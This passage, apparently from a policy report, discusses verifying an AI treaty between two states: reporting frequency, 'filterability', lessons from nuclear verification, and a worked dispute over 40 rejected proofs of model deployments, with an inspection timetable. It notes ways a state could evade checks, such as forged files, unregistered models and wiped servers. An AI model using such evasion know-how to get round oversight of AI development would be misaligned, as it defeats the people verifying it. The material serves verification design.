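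A could report only once a quarter, and only whether it had stayed below the threshold. B would then learn much less about A's laboratories, but a 100-day run could be almost finished before the next report. More frequent reports would warn B earlier but also give it a more detailed record.

This can set off a cycle in which A restricts access because it fears spying, and B becomes less certain that A is complying. Opponents of the treaty in B then use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which make A more afraid of spying. Daley wants to slow the cycle with "filterability", which means that a monitoring channel should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state confirm what the other side collected and kept. Technical experts would test how much information leaks when B asks many questions and combines the answers. Daley considers it unproven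 that this can work against a state.

Panda and James McKeon warn that designing an agreement for the worst case is another way to lose it. In their experience of nuclear weapons policy, governments find it hard to ignore the worst scenarios when the stakes are high, and uncertainty about a rival pushes them into costly reactions. They also say politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

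Much of the research on AI verification deliberately assumes the worst. Harack and colleagues adopt four pessimistic assumptions, including that decentralised training is easy, and argue that a scheme that survives them will also work under better conditions. Such assumptions are reasonable for a signature scheme or a sealed meter, since a state will exploit any flaw it finds, but they are a poor test of whether to sign a treaty, because someone can always describe another way to cheat. Daley expects opponents to use this tactic to block agreements.

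*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of what nuclear agreements suggest for AI, recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly when the political will exists. A and B could start with a chip registry and inspections, under a treaty that already gives them the right to add cable taps later.

Panda and McKeon also separate two kinds of nuclear verification that people often confuse. The IAEA checks that civilian programmes within a state stay civilian, whereas arms control treaties let states check each other. Checking a chip registry resembles the IAEA's work, and checking a limit on training runs resembles arms control verification. A and B need both kinds, because an inspectorate that does only IAEA-style checks would have no mandate to judge a disputed training run.

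### When a proof fails

Suppose B asks for proofs of 2,400 replies that A's services gave in February. On 3 March, B's software accepts 2,360 of the proofs and rejects 40, all from one of A's eight data centres.

A rejected proof doesn't yet show that A cheated, because a bug in A's proving software can also spoil the proof of a true statement. Suppose B initially saw a 1% chance that A was cheating in a way that would spoil some proofs, and honest faults spoil some proofs in one month out of ten. The rejection raises the chance that A is cheating to about 9%. If an honest A could repair the proofs within three days 95% of the time and a cheating A never could, missing that deadline would raise the chance to about 67%. B learns more from whether A repairs the proofs in time than from the original failure.

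Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings: requests for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of some chips, and partial penalties. A and B could agree on a timetable for these before any dispute arises.

| Deadline | Who acts | Step | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Both states | Log the rejected files and run two independent verifiers on them | If only one verifier rejects them, one of the two has a bug |
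| Day 3 | A | Make new proofs for the same logged replies | If they pass, the old proofs were faulty and the replies are genuine |
| Day 7 | Joint inspectorate | Rerun the 40 prompts on the tested weights | If the replies match, the proving software is at fault |
| Day 10 | Inspectors, with A's escorts | Examine that one data centre | Which weights its servers hold |
| Day 14 | Both governments | Decide whether its chips must pause | A pause would stop a breach that was still going on there |

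B has to hand over the rejected files on the first day. A and any third state can then run the verifiers themselves, so B cannot invent a failure. The message could go through an emergency channel like the one China and the United States have been planning. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but notification alone would not give anyone the right to inspect anything.

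In this case both verifiers reject all 40 files, so a bug in B's software is unlikely. A then suggests that somebody stole its signing key and sent forged files. A stolen key could explain the forgeries, but it would not stop A from making valid proofs. A still has the log and the weights and can sign new proofs with a replacement key in front of officials from both states, so the deadline still applies.

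On day 3, A still cannot produce valid proofs. Its engineers find in their records that the servers at that site had restarted with the January version of the model. The inspectorate evaluated that version and has the commitment to its weights on file. On day 5, A makes 40 new proofs against the January commitment, and all of them pass. A kept its promise to deploy only evaluated models but recorded the wrong version in its log. The inspectors need only a short visit to confirm that the site now runs the current version.

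A could clear itself because it had kept the old weights and registered the commitment before the dispute began. If the treaty let A register commitments afterwards, A could produce one to fit any model it had secretly used.

If no registered commitment fits, the replies probably came from a model that nobody had evaluated, or A has falsified its log. The inspectors should then go in, but A could have wiped the servers long before day 10. B therefore needs records that A cannot erase, such as hashes of the traffic on the data centre's cables. If A refuses to supply the data behind a hash, B can treat the refusal as a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation allows a similar presumption.

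A might also blame a company that acted without permission. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A was probably not complicit if it reported the company before B found the breach, but it may have been if it stayed silent.

A and B also need somebody to settle disagreements about the evidence, which a proof cannot do. Baker and colleagues cite arms control studies in favour of a permanent commission of experts from both sides. Daley suggests responding to a confirmed breach with graduated consequences, such as more inspections or the loss of access to the other state's market. Baker and colleagues would allow partial penalties even in doubtful cases, so that a state could not carry out a large breach as a series of small, ambiguous ones.
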